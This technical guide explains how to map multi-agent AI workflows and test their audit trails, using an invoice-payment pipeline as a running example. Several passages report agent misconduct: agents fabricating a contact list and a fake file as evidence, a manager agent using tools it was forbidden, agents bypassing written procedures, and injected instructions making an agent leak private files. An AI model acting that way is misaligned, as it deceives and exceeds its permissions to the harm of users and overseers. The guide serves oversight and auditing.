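# Mapping agent workflows and testing their audit trails before rollout

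## What an audit of an agent system has to establish

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. A tool is any function the program lets the model call, such as a database query, a web search or a bank transfer. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the requested tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow by this loop of planning, acting and observing.

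A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages, tasks or shared memory to one another. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, with some context and authority, to another agent or to a person. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, finance and online retail, and reported in August 2026 that few organisations deliberately connect agents, with coding the main exception. Some do chain tightly scoped agents in stages, often with only one active at a time.

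### An invoice pipeline and its fault

For example, a company with a staged pipeline of that kind receives a supplier invoice for €12,400. An intake agent reads it, looks up the supplier in the supplier register and writes the details to a memory that all the agents share. A matching agent checks the invoice against the purchase order. A routing agent sends any invoice above €10,000 to a human approver, who approves this one. A payment agent then instructs the payment service to pay it.

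In one run, the register holds two entries for the supplier, and the intake agent selects the outdated one. Every later step works as designed. The purchase order matches, the amount crosses the threshold, the approver approves the payment, and the payment service accepts the transfer. The money goes to an old account. No component raises an error, and the company may learn of the problem only when the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

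At that point the company has, at best, a trace to work from, which is the ordered record of the steps of one run. A trace consists of timed entries, or spans, each covering one step and usually linked to the span that called it. A full trace would include the instructions, the documents the agents retrieved, every tool call with its output, the reads and writes to memory, and the messages between agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives roughly this list, but many real traces contain much less.

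### Why an ordinary log falls short

Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. If a log shows that the program sent a payment, the source code usually explains how it reached that step. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and the next run may differ.

How much an agent's runs differ depends on what one compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office-type tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The models mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical), but the arguments they passed to those tools agreed less, at 0.69. The varying arguments did little harm on these tasks, since they did not predict failure, while varying tool sequences did. Arguments would matter a great deal in the invoice fault. Two runs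 can call identical tools in identical order even if one selects the current supplier entry and the other selects the outdated one, and a log of tool names would not show the difference.

Those were older models, but newer ones still vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the latest from mid-2026, five times per task, with random sampling switched off wherever the model allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a varying order, which the researchers note complicates compliance auditing. This happens partly because tiny differences compound. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that two such runs on coding tasks typically diverged after 32 tokens (word fragments) for one model and 56 for another, very early in the run.

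A benchmark score can miss differences in what an agent does. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran medical-record agents five times on identical inputs. With the larger of their two models, at the more random of two settings, 43 of 50 tasks produced a medical order in at least one run. In 28 of the 43, the runs disagreed on a coded value, a dose or the substance to test for. In 22, the benchmark gave the same failing mark to materially different behaviour. Both models were small, and they claim only that such divergence exists and that a score can miss it. An investigator therefore can't rely on a rerun to find out what an agent did, so the record of the original run has to show it.

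An audit also has to establish which instruction authorised each action. An agent told to clear the week's invoices chooses its own steps and may pass part of the job to other agents. Suppose two clerks start the pipeline at once, one for new invoices and one for overdue ones, and both jobs go through the same payment agent. If no log entry identifies the clerk's instruction, the €12,400 payment may fit either clerk equally well. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) states the problem generally. Let *E* be the recorded events and *D* the delegations, meaning the grants of authority under which agents act. The auditor wants a relation *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* that assigns each event to its delegation. If nothing in the telemetry depends on *R*, two different versions of *R* produce the same telemetry, and no later analysis can choose between them.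 (The paper's six-event example does not quite work, because both of its assignments pick out the same three events, but the general argument holds.) Links between spans help only when they happen to match the instructions. Retries and parallel jobs can spread one instruction over several traces, and one trace can contain work done under several instructions.

An audit also has to establish what a later agent relied on. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by holding an agent's own evidence fixed and changing only whether it saw a message from an earlier agent. Across five benchmarks and five receiving models, the receivers answered 2,667 items correctly without the message. With the message, they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong, and the share reached 32% in the worst combination of model and benchmark. In 77 of the 82 newly wrong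 answers that the researchers inspected, the receiver had adopted the earlier agent's specific mistake. Where the sample was large enough to judge, neither relabelling the message as unverified tool output nor instructing the receiver to put the evidence first had a detectable effect. Deleting all messages is not a solution either, because removing correct ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

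For the invoice, the matching agent could receive a correct purchase order and still take the supplier's details from the intake agent's note. A log would show that both inputs arrived, but not which one determined the agent's choice. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what influences a decision and what supports it, since a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it.

Shared memory makes this worse, because nobody has to send a message. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. The others took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list over four days while people kept telling them it was not there. A record of the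 file's provenance (who had created it and from what) would have distinguished it from a real find.

Errors do not always get through. *EAIR* (2026), a study of enterprise agents, found that in one set of 240 workflow runs, 149 were routed past the reviewer who held the relevant policy, yet only 6 carried the failure through approval. Later checks are worth having, but they fail on the outdated supplier because none of them covers the bank account. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking handoffs, points out that a multi-agent system can fail while every agent looks reasonable on its own. It also warns against estimating the reliability of the whole by multiplying the agents' separate success rates. That formula, *pⁿ* for *n* stages that each succeed with probability *p*, assumes independent errors, which is not the case when agents reuse each other's output.

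Whether an investigator can recover any of this later depends on the harness, the code that runs between model calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that audit evidence is created or lost in this code.

### Accountability, auditability, auditing and monitoring

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the aim, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and assign responsibility where it did not. Auditability is the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the activity of using that evidence to reach a finding. A company can hire excellent auditors who cannot reach a finding because the system kept no record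 of the intake agent's choice of supplier entry, or it can build an auditable pipeline that nobody audits.

Monitoring means watching the system as it runs, in order to raise an alarm or step in. It overlaps with auditing. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) define a monitor as a program that takes the history so far and returns a verdict *f* on some rule: satisfied, violated, or neither yet. Their log auditor applies the same *f* to a stored history of steps *p*₁, …, *pₙ*, one prefix at a time, and returns the sequence *f*(*p*₁), *f*(*p*₁, *p*₂), …, *f*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*). Any monitor can therefore audit old logs, at least for rules that somebody has written down. One of their sample rules, which forbids transactions above $10,000 without human authorization, is nearly the same as the routing agent's. A monitor for that rule would have correctly passed the €12,400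 payment.

Monitoring requires seeing a step only once, while an auditor, who may come from outside months later, needs surviving evidence that a stranger can check. A monitor that blocks a bad payment also doesn't make anyone accountable for it, since somebody still has to explain how the payment came up. Dashboards have a similar limit. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that an approval took place, from a decision trail, which also preserves what the reviewer saw. Someone who approved €12,400 after seeing only the supplier's name and the amount approved something different from someone who also saw the account number and the date of the register entry.

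### Five questions

Nian and colleagues write an audit's finding as a verdict, *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), whose five parts are the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

**What was done?** A log may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the result, so nobody can reconstruct the action. For the invoice, the auditor needs to know which register entry the intake agent selected. A log line that reads "supplier lookup, success" is accurate but omits this.

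An audit has to establish the context in which the agent acted. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second version. If the record keeps only the final send, the email appears to have passed on the first attempt. Similarly, someone auditing the invoice would want to know whether the lookup returned both supplier entries or only the old one. Getting both points to a bad choice by the agent, while getting only the old one points to an error in the register.

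**Did it keep the rules?** An audit can find that the run complied, that it violated a rule, or that a rule is undecidable because the record lacks the information needed to tell. Undecidable differs from a monitor's "neither yet" because more steps may resolve "neither yet", while waiting cannot resolve an undecidable rule. The invoice run kept the approval rule and the matching rule. A rule that payments go only to a supplier's current account is undecidable unless the record shows the account and its status on that day. If the company never wrote such a rule, the run complied with every rule even though the money went to the wrong place.

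**Who was responsible?** In a simple log, the payment agent appears responsible because it acted last. But the intake agent made the selection, a person approved it, another person started the job, and somebody left an outdated entry in the register. The auditor needs the whole chain of responsibility, from the component that acted back to whoever started the task. Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways that tracing this chain can fail: not finding the agent that caused the outcome, and finding the agent but no accountable person or organisation behind it.

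**Can the evidence be trusted?** If an administrator can edit the log without detection, the answers to the other four questions depend on the administrator's honesty.

Nian and colleagues argue informally for exactly five, on the grounds that each can fail while the others hold and that other candidates, such as timeliness, reduce to one of these. They do not prove that the list is complete, and they have not yet carried out a full audit of this kind on a deployed system. Their formal treatment also covers only rules a machine can check, which excludes rules such as "do not reveal who the customer is". The five still work well as a list of questions to ask about the invoice, and they come with metrics for scoring a record before rollout.

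### The working sequence

A company could learn all this before its first lost payment by causing faults on purpose where no money moves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises injecting faults to test how errors spread through an arrangement of agents, because a diagram will not show it. The checks themselves need the same testing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in production, describes 67 automated checks whose code sat in a field that the checking program did not read. For months, each check ran nothing and passed. The error was discovered only when someone deliberately sabotaged the system to validate a new check, and the check still passed.

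The work before rollout goes in this order:

1. Map the workflow: its steps, handoffs, decision points, permissions and data. For the invoice, the choice between supplier entries has to appear as a decision, though it looks like a lookup.
2. Specify what the audit record must hold for each of them.
3. Simulate runs with stand-ins for the users, the register and the payment service.
4. Plant faults, the outdated supplier entry among them.
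5. Score the record by giving it to someone who does not know which fault went in, and see which of the five questions they can answer.
6. Repair the record or the workflow, then run the same faults again.
7. Roll out, starting with payments the company could afford to lose.

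## Mapping the steps, handoffs and decisions of a workflow

A workflow map describes what a system should do, and the company draws it before rollout. An auditor needs the map because a log contains only what happened. If nobody approved the €12,400 payment, the log has no entry for the missing approval, and someone can find the omission only by comparing the run with the map. Agents do leave steps out. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents follow written procedures, ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had either never made a required call or had skipped the step that an ordering rule referred to.

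### Building the map

Mapping starts with a list of agents, tools, data stores and people. The invoice pipeline has four agents, whose tools look up suppliers and purchase orders and instruct payments. The data is stored in the supplier register, the purchase-order system and the shared memory. The people are the clerks who start the jobs, the approver, and whoever maintains the supplier register. The maintainer is easy to forget because they take no part in a run, but they were responsible for removing the outdated entry.

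Some items on the list can hide a whole process. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents call one another as tools. Each tool may be a single agent or a full business process with further agents and human tasks, and the interface doesn't show the calling agent which. Whoever draws the map therefore has to check what each tool contains.

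The list also has to stop where the company's control ends. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and the open internet, where no central authority exists. The payment service belongs to a bank, which the company doesn't control, so the map records only what goes to the bank and what comes back.

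The next things to map are the steps and branches, including retries, fallbacks, timeouts and escalations. Nian and colleagues report that current traces rarely represent these, or approvals and handoffs, as identifiable phases. If a trace shows no retry, then either none took place or nobody recorded it. With a map, the auditor at least knows where one could have occurred. In the invoice pipeline, the dangerous retry is the payment. If the payment service accepts a transfer but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again without checking pays twice.

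Each decision point then needs its options, its inputs, the authority that the choice requires, and an owner, meaning the person who answers for the rule behind it. For the invoice pipeline the result could look like this:

| Step and actor | Options | Inputs | Authority and owner | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice (intake agent) | accept, return | invoice | read only; accounts clerk | send to the clerk |
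| Look up the supplier (intake agent) | none | supplier name | read only; register maintainer | retry once, then escalate |
| Select an entry (intake agent) | any entry found, or none | all entries, with status and date | current entries only; register maintainer | escalate if several fit |
| Write a note to shared memory (intake agent, handoff) | none | selected entry, invoice | this invoice's note only; accounts clerk | stop the run |
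| Match the order (matching agent) | match, mismatch | invoice, order, note | no changes to either; purchasing manager | send to purchasing |
| Route (routing agent, handoff) | approver, direct payment | amount | €10,000 threshold; finance manager | send to the approver |
| Approve (person) | approve, reject, ask | supplier, amount, account, entry date | approver's spending limit; finance manager | deputy after two days |
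| Pay (payment agent) | pay, hold | note, and approval if needed | approved amount and account; treasurer | check status before any retry |

A programmer would probably write the lookup and the selection as one function, so a map drawn from the code would show them as one box, with no owner for the selection.

### Permissions and duties

The map also has to give each agent a set of allowed actions and duties. Logs are a poor place to find these afterwards: *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, found that logging systems commonly keep inputs and outputs, while fewer keep the permissions that governed an action. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose sorting the rules into an allowlist of safe actions that need no confirmation, a mustlist of actions that have to follow, a set that a person must confirm, and a blocklist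 of actions the system always denies. Applied to the invoice agents:

| Agent | May do | Must do | Needs confirmation | May never do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | read invoices and the register, write its note | name the entry it selected | choosing among several current entries | edit the register |
| Matching | read the order and the note | compare supplier, items and amount | accepting a price difference | change the note |
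| Routing | read the amount | send invoices above €10,000 to the approver | lowering an amount after a correction | instruct a payment |
| Payment | pay each cleared invoice once | use the account in the approved record | paying a recently changed account | read or edit the register |

Rules for an agent have to cover sequences of tool calls and data flows as well as permissions for single tools. Doshi and colleagues describe a case in which injected instructions made an agent read private files on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and then publish their contents. An agent could hold both permissions for good reasons. The researchers also want software outside the agent to intercept each call, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent following the rules. To test the idea, they wrote a formal model of a calendar agent and had a program search all its possible runs up to a fixed length.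 The search found that private data could reach outside emails without the rules but not with them. The test covered only the model, and the enforcement software had not yet been built.

### What each notation captures

Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is the standard way to draw company procedures. Boxes stand for tasks, diamonds for branches, and horizontal lanes for whoever does the work. It would clearly show the €10,000 branch and the handoff to the approver. In *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows*, Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2024) found that BPMN's support for agents is very limited. An agent can have a lane, but no symbol marks it as an agent, and its uncertainty fits only in a text note. Showing that an agent reviews its own answer requires an artificial loop. Their extension adds agent lanes with a role and a trust score from 0 to 100, tasks with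 a stated review method, and branches that specify how agents reach a joint decision, for instance by voting. The trust score seems the weakest part, because one number for the intake agent doesn't help anyone judge whether it picked the right supplier entry.

Orchestration frameworks such as LangGraph run state graphs, in which nodes are steps, edges are permitted transitions, and all nodes read and write a shared state. Fillies and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind the software, convert BPMN into such a graph. A branch becomes a function that tests the shared state, and a point where parallel paths join becomes a barrier that waits for all of them. The process fixes the order of the tasks, and the agent decides how to do each one. Because the diagram is also the program, the two are less likely to become inconsistent. But the agent's loop of model and tool calls stays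 inside a single node, and a graph taken from code doesn't identify owners.

Data-flow diagrams follow information instead of control. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) convert chronological logs into graphs of tool calls and the data that passes between them, because the order of events obscures which data each step used. For the invoice, such a graph traces the account number from the register through the intake agent's note to the payment instruction, and shows that no independent source confirms the number. However, the graph shows authority poorly. If the payment agent never reads the approval, no data passes between the two steps, and the approval may look unconnected to the payment.

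Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the losses a company wants to avoid. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the steps. Analysts define the losses and the hazardous states that lead to them, map who controls what and through which feedback, look for unsafe versions of every control action, and work out how each could happen. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For "instruct payment", the wrong circumstances include an account that is no longer current, so checking for them leads analysts directly to the fault.

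STPA can also expose gaps in the record. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to an AI tool that performs safety analyses and found hazards that included an unlogged model call and two outputs with nothing to show that they came from different model versions. The method takes a lot of skilled labour, and its results depend on the losses people think of at the start. For the invoice pipeline, it would be reasonable to draw the order of steps in BPMN or as a state graph, add the path of the account number, and use STPA only for the actions that move money.

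### Execution edges and dependency edges

These diagrams mix two relations that an auditor has to distinguish. An execution edge records that one step ran after another or was called by it. A dependency edge records that a step relied on another step's output. In the invoice run, the payment has an execution edge from the approval and a dependency edge from the intake agent's note, which supplied the account number.

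Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, combines execution and dependency edges in one graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*ₓ, *E*_D, *τ*, *t*, *σ*). *V* contains the agents, decisions, tool calls and resources, with types *τ* and times *t*. *E*ₓ contains the execution edges, which any trace already records. *E*_D contains the dependency edges, and *σ* grades each of these by the evidence for it. A dependency edge is observed if the trace shows the access, for example a step that reads a named database row. It is declared if the company added logging to capture reads and writes that the raw trace omits. It is inferred if somebody assumed it.

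The weakest assumption is that every step used every earlier one. A run of *n* steps then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dependency edges, or 28 for the eight steps of the invoice, and these edges add no information beyond the length of the run. Even an observed edge shows only that two steps touched the same resource, not that one relied on the other. The matching agent would get observed edges from both the purchase order and the note, whichever one it followed.

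Zhao then tested whether dependency edges help to predict which runs fail, using about 3,100 recorded runs from the six corpora. Two corpora covered database tasks, three covered software engineering and one covered web navigation. The baseline predicted failure from the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao measured the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding features of the dependency graph raised ROC-AUC on three corpora, by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142, but not on the others. When Zhao resampled whole tasks instead of runs, only the largest gain stayed clearly above zero, and one corpus had too few tasks to tell.

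Such a gain might come from the number of links rather than from what they connect. To test this, Zhao built a rewired graph in which each step depends on as many earlier steps as before, but on different ones, and preregistered the prediction that the recovered graph would outperform it. The prediction failed, as the two graphs did not differ significantly on any corpus after correction for multiple tests, and the average difference was −0.0003. The test had limited power to detect a difference because rewiring leaves two of the four features unchanged, and Zhao does not conclude that the links are worthless.

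The negative result counts against using dependency edges to predict failures. It matters less for an audit, where the auditor needs to know which note a particular payment relied on. A rewired graph would show the wrong note even if it predicted failures equally well.

Dependency edges can also be added to the map before anything runs. *auditable*, an open-source tool built on GRADE, checks a declared plan and identifies the step that the rest depends on. In the invoice pipeline, that would probably be the intake agent's work. In the project's own example, an agent approved a payment of $2,083.20 when the budget was sufficient. Six days later the budget had fallen below that amount, so the decision was no longer valid even though every step had run in order.

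### Discovering a map from recorded runs

Process mining draws a map of the workflow from an event log, in which each row has a run number, an activity and a time. It uses these rows to work out which activities follow which. The designers can then compare what they intended with what the system does.

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) describes 290 runs of a toy calculator made of three agents, all on the same formula. A manager was supposed to delegate, a second agent to break up expressions, and a third to calculate with arithmetic tools. The manager's instructions forbade it to call tools, yet in most runs it did the arithmetic itself. Giving the manager an explicitly empty tool list reduced the problem, but only stricter wording in the task and the manager's instructions confined the tools to the calculator agent. The demonstration was small and used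 one older model, but it shows why a permission table needs checking against real runs.

Fournier and colleagues also separate decision points, where the specification requires a branch, from variation points, where the agents diverge without being told to. In the invoice map, the €10,000 threshold is a decision point. If the matching agent only sometimes consults the register, that is a variation point, and somebody should either specify or remove it.

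A mined map can miss rare branches. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in a share *p* of runs, the number of runs *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05. For a 1% branch, that takes 299 runs. Seeing every branch takes more runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) derive a bound of *N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/*δ*) runs for *r* transitions that each occur in at least a share *p* of runs, where *δ* is the chance of missing any of them. For one coding agent with 51 transitions, this gives 693 runs when *p* is 1% and *δ* is 5%. Both formulas assume that runs are independent. The same limits apply to how much of a map simulated runs can cover.

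Mined maps also show the order of steps but not their content. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) mined an access-control system and got a map with three nodes: an orchestrator, a branch to two checking agents, and a loop back for the final decision. The final answers fell into two large groups, 58 that followed one rule for granting access and 37 that apologised and refused. The paper found these groups by clustering the text of the answers, which the map does not contain. For the invoice fault, a mined map therefore leaves out the same information as a log of tool names.

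### Measuring where a run leaves the map

Conformance checking compares a recorded run with the map. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the current standard method, which is to find the path through the map closest to the run and line the two up. An activity in the run with no counterpart on the map counts as inserted, and one on the map with no counterpart in the run counts as missing. Each inserted or missing activity adds a penalty, here one point.

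Suppose that in another run the routing agent sends a €12,400 invoice straight to payment, and the payment agent, which has no business in the register, looks up the supplier again before it pays:

| Map | read | look up | select | write | match | route | approve | – | pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | read | look up | select | write | match | route | – | look up | pay |

The alignment cost is 2, for one missing approval and one inserted lookup. In the worst case, nothing would match, and all eight steps of the map and all eight of the run would count, for a cost of 16. The fitness of the run is therefore 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. The formula weights all steps equally, so the score is fairly high even though the run skipped the only human check. A checker also needs the invoice amount to choose the right branch. With only the step names, it would match this run to the path for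 small invoices, which requires no approval, and would report just the extra lookup.

The run with the original fault scores a perfect 1 because every step ran in its place. Catching the fault requires a rule about content. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts conformance checking to allow this by replacing the single path with a list of weighted rules about tool calls, their order and their arguments. A run's score is *C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all rules). If the company gives weight 5 to "approval comes before any payment above €10,000", and weight 1 each to "matching comes before payment", "each invoice gets one payment" and "the payment agent stays out of the register", the deviating run scores 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. Adding a rule that payments go only to current accounts would expose the original fault, if the record contains enough information to check it. The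 scores depend heavily on the chosen weights.

Software can check some of these rules during the run and block a payment that has no approval. Others, such as a duty to file a receipt at some point, stay at "neither yet" until the run ends. When Elkoussy and Perez tested blocking on seven models, a block with a warning improved compliance in five but slightly lowered it in two of the stronger ones. Ending a run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models.

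Conformance checks find violations that outcome tests miss. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Some of the rules were minor, such as a ban on sending text and a tool call in one message. In a more serious case, *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) gave four open-weight models written business procedures. In a task to verify business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that bypassed the procedure.

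High conformance can also mislead. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) found that every recorded case fitted the map perfectly. But the researchers had mined the map from the same records, which contained 884 different paths, and it was loose enough to permit nearly anything. They concluded that the hospital had no prescribed procedure to conform to. A company that mines its map from early runs of the invoice pipeline and checks later runs against it could have the same problem, because the map may include the skipped approval as a normal path.

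### Checking code and configuration

Part of the map can come from inspecting the system without running it. Many agents reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a program that checks the servers behind those tools for risky capabilities and recommends tighter limits. In the invoice pipeline, such a check might show that the register tool can also edit entries, which the permission table forbids.

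*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) has a broader scope. Its scanner looks for passwords and keys left in files, excessive privileges, unsafe tool configurations, and paths by which text from a user or a model could reach a dangerous operation such as running code. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities, it found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11. Agent Audit's scanner follows data only within a single function, so it couldn't trace an account number from the intake agent to the payment agent.

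Nian and colleagues used this tool's scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Tool misuse, which here means a tool function accepts input from the model without validating it, accounted for 64% of all findings. The researchers argue that a system with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy audit evidence, and they call the result a lower bound.

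The scan is at best a proxy for how well a project can be audited, as Nian and colleagues partly acknowledge. It measured whether someone could abuse the tools, so a project could fix all 617 problems and still keep no record of which supplier entry its agent selected, while one with careless input checks could log every call in full. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and several of the projects are research code, not company systems. A static check aimed at auditing would look at whether the code logs each consequential call, has a place for an approval, and pins the version of each add-on, all of which Nian and colleagues also list. CatchBench, a separate benchmark, compares how detectable failures are before, during and after a run.

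### Agents that plan freely

The invoice pipeline is easy to map because it hardly varies. An agent that makes its own plan is harder to map because its steps can differ each time it carries out the same procedure. The smallest model that Schabert and Peters tested took an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and up to 44 on one of them. Changing the model can also change the pattern. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which covers 143,209 runs, found that agents with nearly equal success rates follow reproducibly different workflows.

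A map can show what an agent is able to do without predicting the path it will take. The agent can act only through the tools it has, pass work only through the channels that exist, and change only the systems it can reach, and the company decides all of these. Research on business processes has moved in the same direction. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a manifesto, calls the idea "framed autonomy". De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) define it mathematically in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, where the specification sets goals and guardrails because nobody can fully control the agents.

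Some evidence suggests that free-planning agents are more regular than they look. Cho and colleagues reduced the traces in twelve public datasets to maps of 7 to 43 states, which could replay almost all of the held-out runs. On one set of customer-service tasks, a single map built from the runs of four models fitted all four perfectly. The maps are small because the method creates one state per type of activity, plus a starting state. Still, they rejected at least 99.9% of real runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they capture something about order. Different models can share a map and still tend to take different routes through it, which would reconcile this result with the study of coding agents.

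A company can also limit the agent's freedom by having a server release one step of the procedure at a time, so that the agent can't see ahead. When Schabert and Peters did this, the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from between 76% and 95%, depending on the model, to between 95% and 99%. Agents almost never reached correct answers without following the procedure. But accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three larger models, and two of them followed the procedure slightly less often than before under a stricter standard that required every expected tool.

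The reply is weakest for agents with very general tools. If an agent has a command line, the map shows "run a command" as one permitted action, which can have almost any side effect. Doshi and colleagues similarly restrict their method to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. For a general agent, the map has to list the files, networks, accounts and credentials that the command line can reach.

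## What the audit record must contain

An auditor comparing a run with the map months later needs a record of what each step did. General requirements for such records can omit details the auditor needs. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a draft control from a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires a trace of each agent action that includes the tools invoked and the inputs and rationale that led to them. The intake agent could meet this requirement by recording the name of the lookup tool, the supplier's name and a sentence on why it needed a lookup. The control does not mention what a tool returned or which option the agent selected, and the invoice fault shows up only in those details.

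### The fields and what they are for

An entry should identify the agent that acted and the version of its software, its prompt, its model and each of its tools. All of these shape the agent's behaviour, and a company can change any of them without changing the others. If somebody edits the intake agent's prompt on Tuesday, an auditor can't treat Monday's and Wednesday's runs as the work of the same agent, even if the software version hasn't changed.

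The audit record needs two fields for the model, one for the model requested and one for the model that responded. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, has both fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the examples "gpt-4" for the request and "gpt-4-0613", a dated version, for the response. The record must include the dated name because a provider can point the general name at a newer version.

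The audit record should contain inputs as the model received them. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results, and it may shorten long items to fit. Suppose the register returned both supplier entries and the harness cut the text off after the first. The register's log would show both entries, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly blame the agent for ignoring the second.

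The entry should then list the options and the one the agent selected. It can also include the agent's written reasons, though they may not explain the choice. For a tool call, the entry should include the actual arguments and result.

Logging memory takes more care than logging a tool call, because agents can overwrite memory. If the log shows only that the matching agent read note 77, and another agent has since edited the note, an auditor who opens it will find text that the matching agent never saw. For each read, the log should therefore record the version of the note and the step that wrote it, and for each write, it should keep the text.

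For a rule check, the record should hold the version of the rule, the values the software tested and the result. It should also show when the software wrote the entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record format with a field for whether an entry dates from before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards can't prove that any check took place before it. The format requires a "before" entry whenever the software denies a decision or escalates one to a person. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, every payment needs one entry for the authorisation beforehand and another for the result afterwards. In the invoice pipeline, an authorisation with no result would show that the payment agent has to check before retrying.

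An approval entry should record who approved, what authority they had that day, when they decided and what was on their screen. It needs a copy of the values the approver saw, not just a link to the supplier's page, which may have changed by the time anyone follows the link.

Errors, retries and blocked attempts are easy to lose. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase, to distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that nobody recorded, though they treat the problem as open. Writing "retries: 0" instead of leaving the field out is a simple partial remedy. In Sharif's format, the last entry of a session should also give the number of entries, so that a missing one is noticeable, and an agent that resumes after a crash has to add an entry documenting the gap.

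The last field is the outcome, which should record the tool's reply separately from the actual effect. The payment service accepted the €12,400 transfer, but that did not show whether the supplier received it.

### Two entries from the faulty run

Suppose that the lookup returned both supplier entries. With all of these fields, the entries for the selection and for the payment could look like this (the values are invented):

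| Field | Selecting the supplier entry | Paying the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Run and entry | run 2291, entry 3 | run 2291, entry 8 |
| Started by | accounts clerk 2, "new invoices" | accounts clerk 2, "new invoices" |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 09:14:06 | 14 September 2026, authorised 11:40:02, result 11:40:03 |
| Agent | intake agent, version 2.3 | payment agent, version 1.9 |
| Model and prompt | vendor-model-2026-08-01, prompt 14 | vendor-model-2026-08-01, prompt 6 |
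| Tool and version | none (the lookup is entry 2) | payment service 4.1 |
| Input as received | invoice text; register entries 118 and 342 in full | note 77; approval from entry 7 |
| Options | 118 (superseded, dated 2021), 342 (current, dated 2026), neither | pay, hold |
| Selected | 118 | pay |
| Tool arguments | none | €12,400, account ending 7741, invoice 5530 |
| Tool result | none | accepted, transfer 90412 |
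| Memory | nothing read or written | read note 77, version 1, which the intake agent wrote in entry 4 |
| Source of the data used | entries 1 and 2 | entry 4 for the account, entry 7 for the approval |
| Rule checks | "current entries only": no check installed | "approval above €10,000": passed; "account matches the approved one": passed |
| Approval | not required | finance approver 1, limit €25,000, at 11:32; screen showed supplier, amount, account and date of the register entry |
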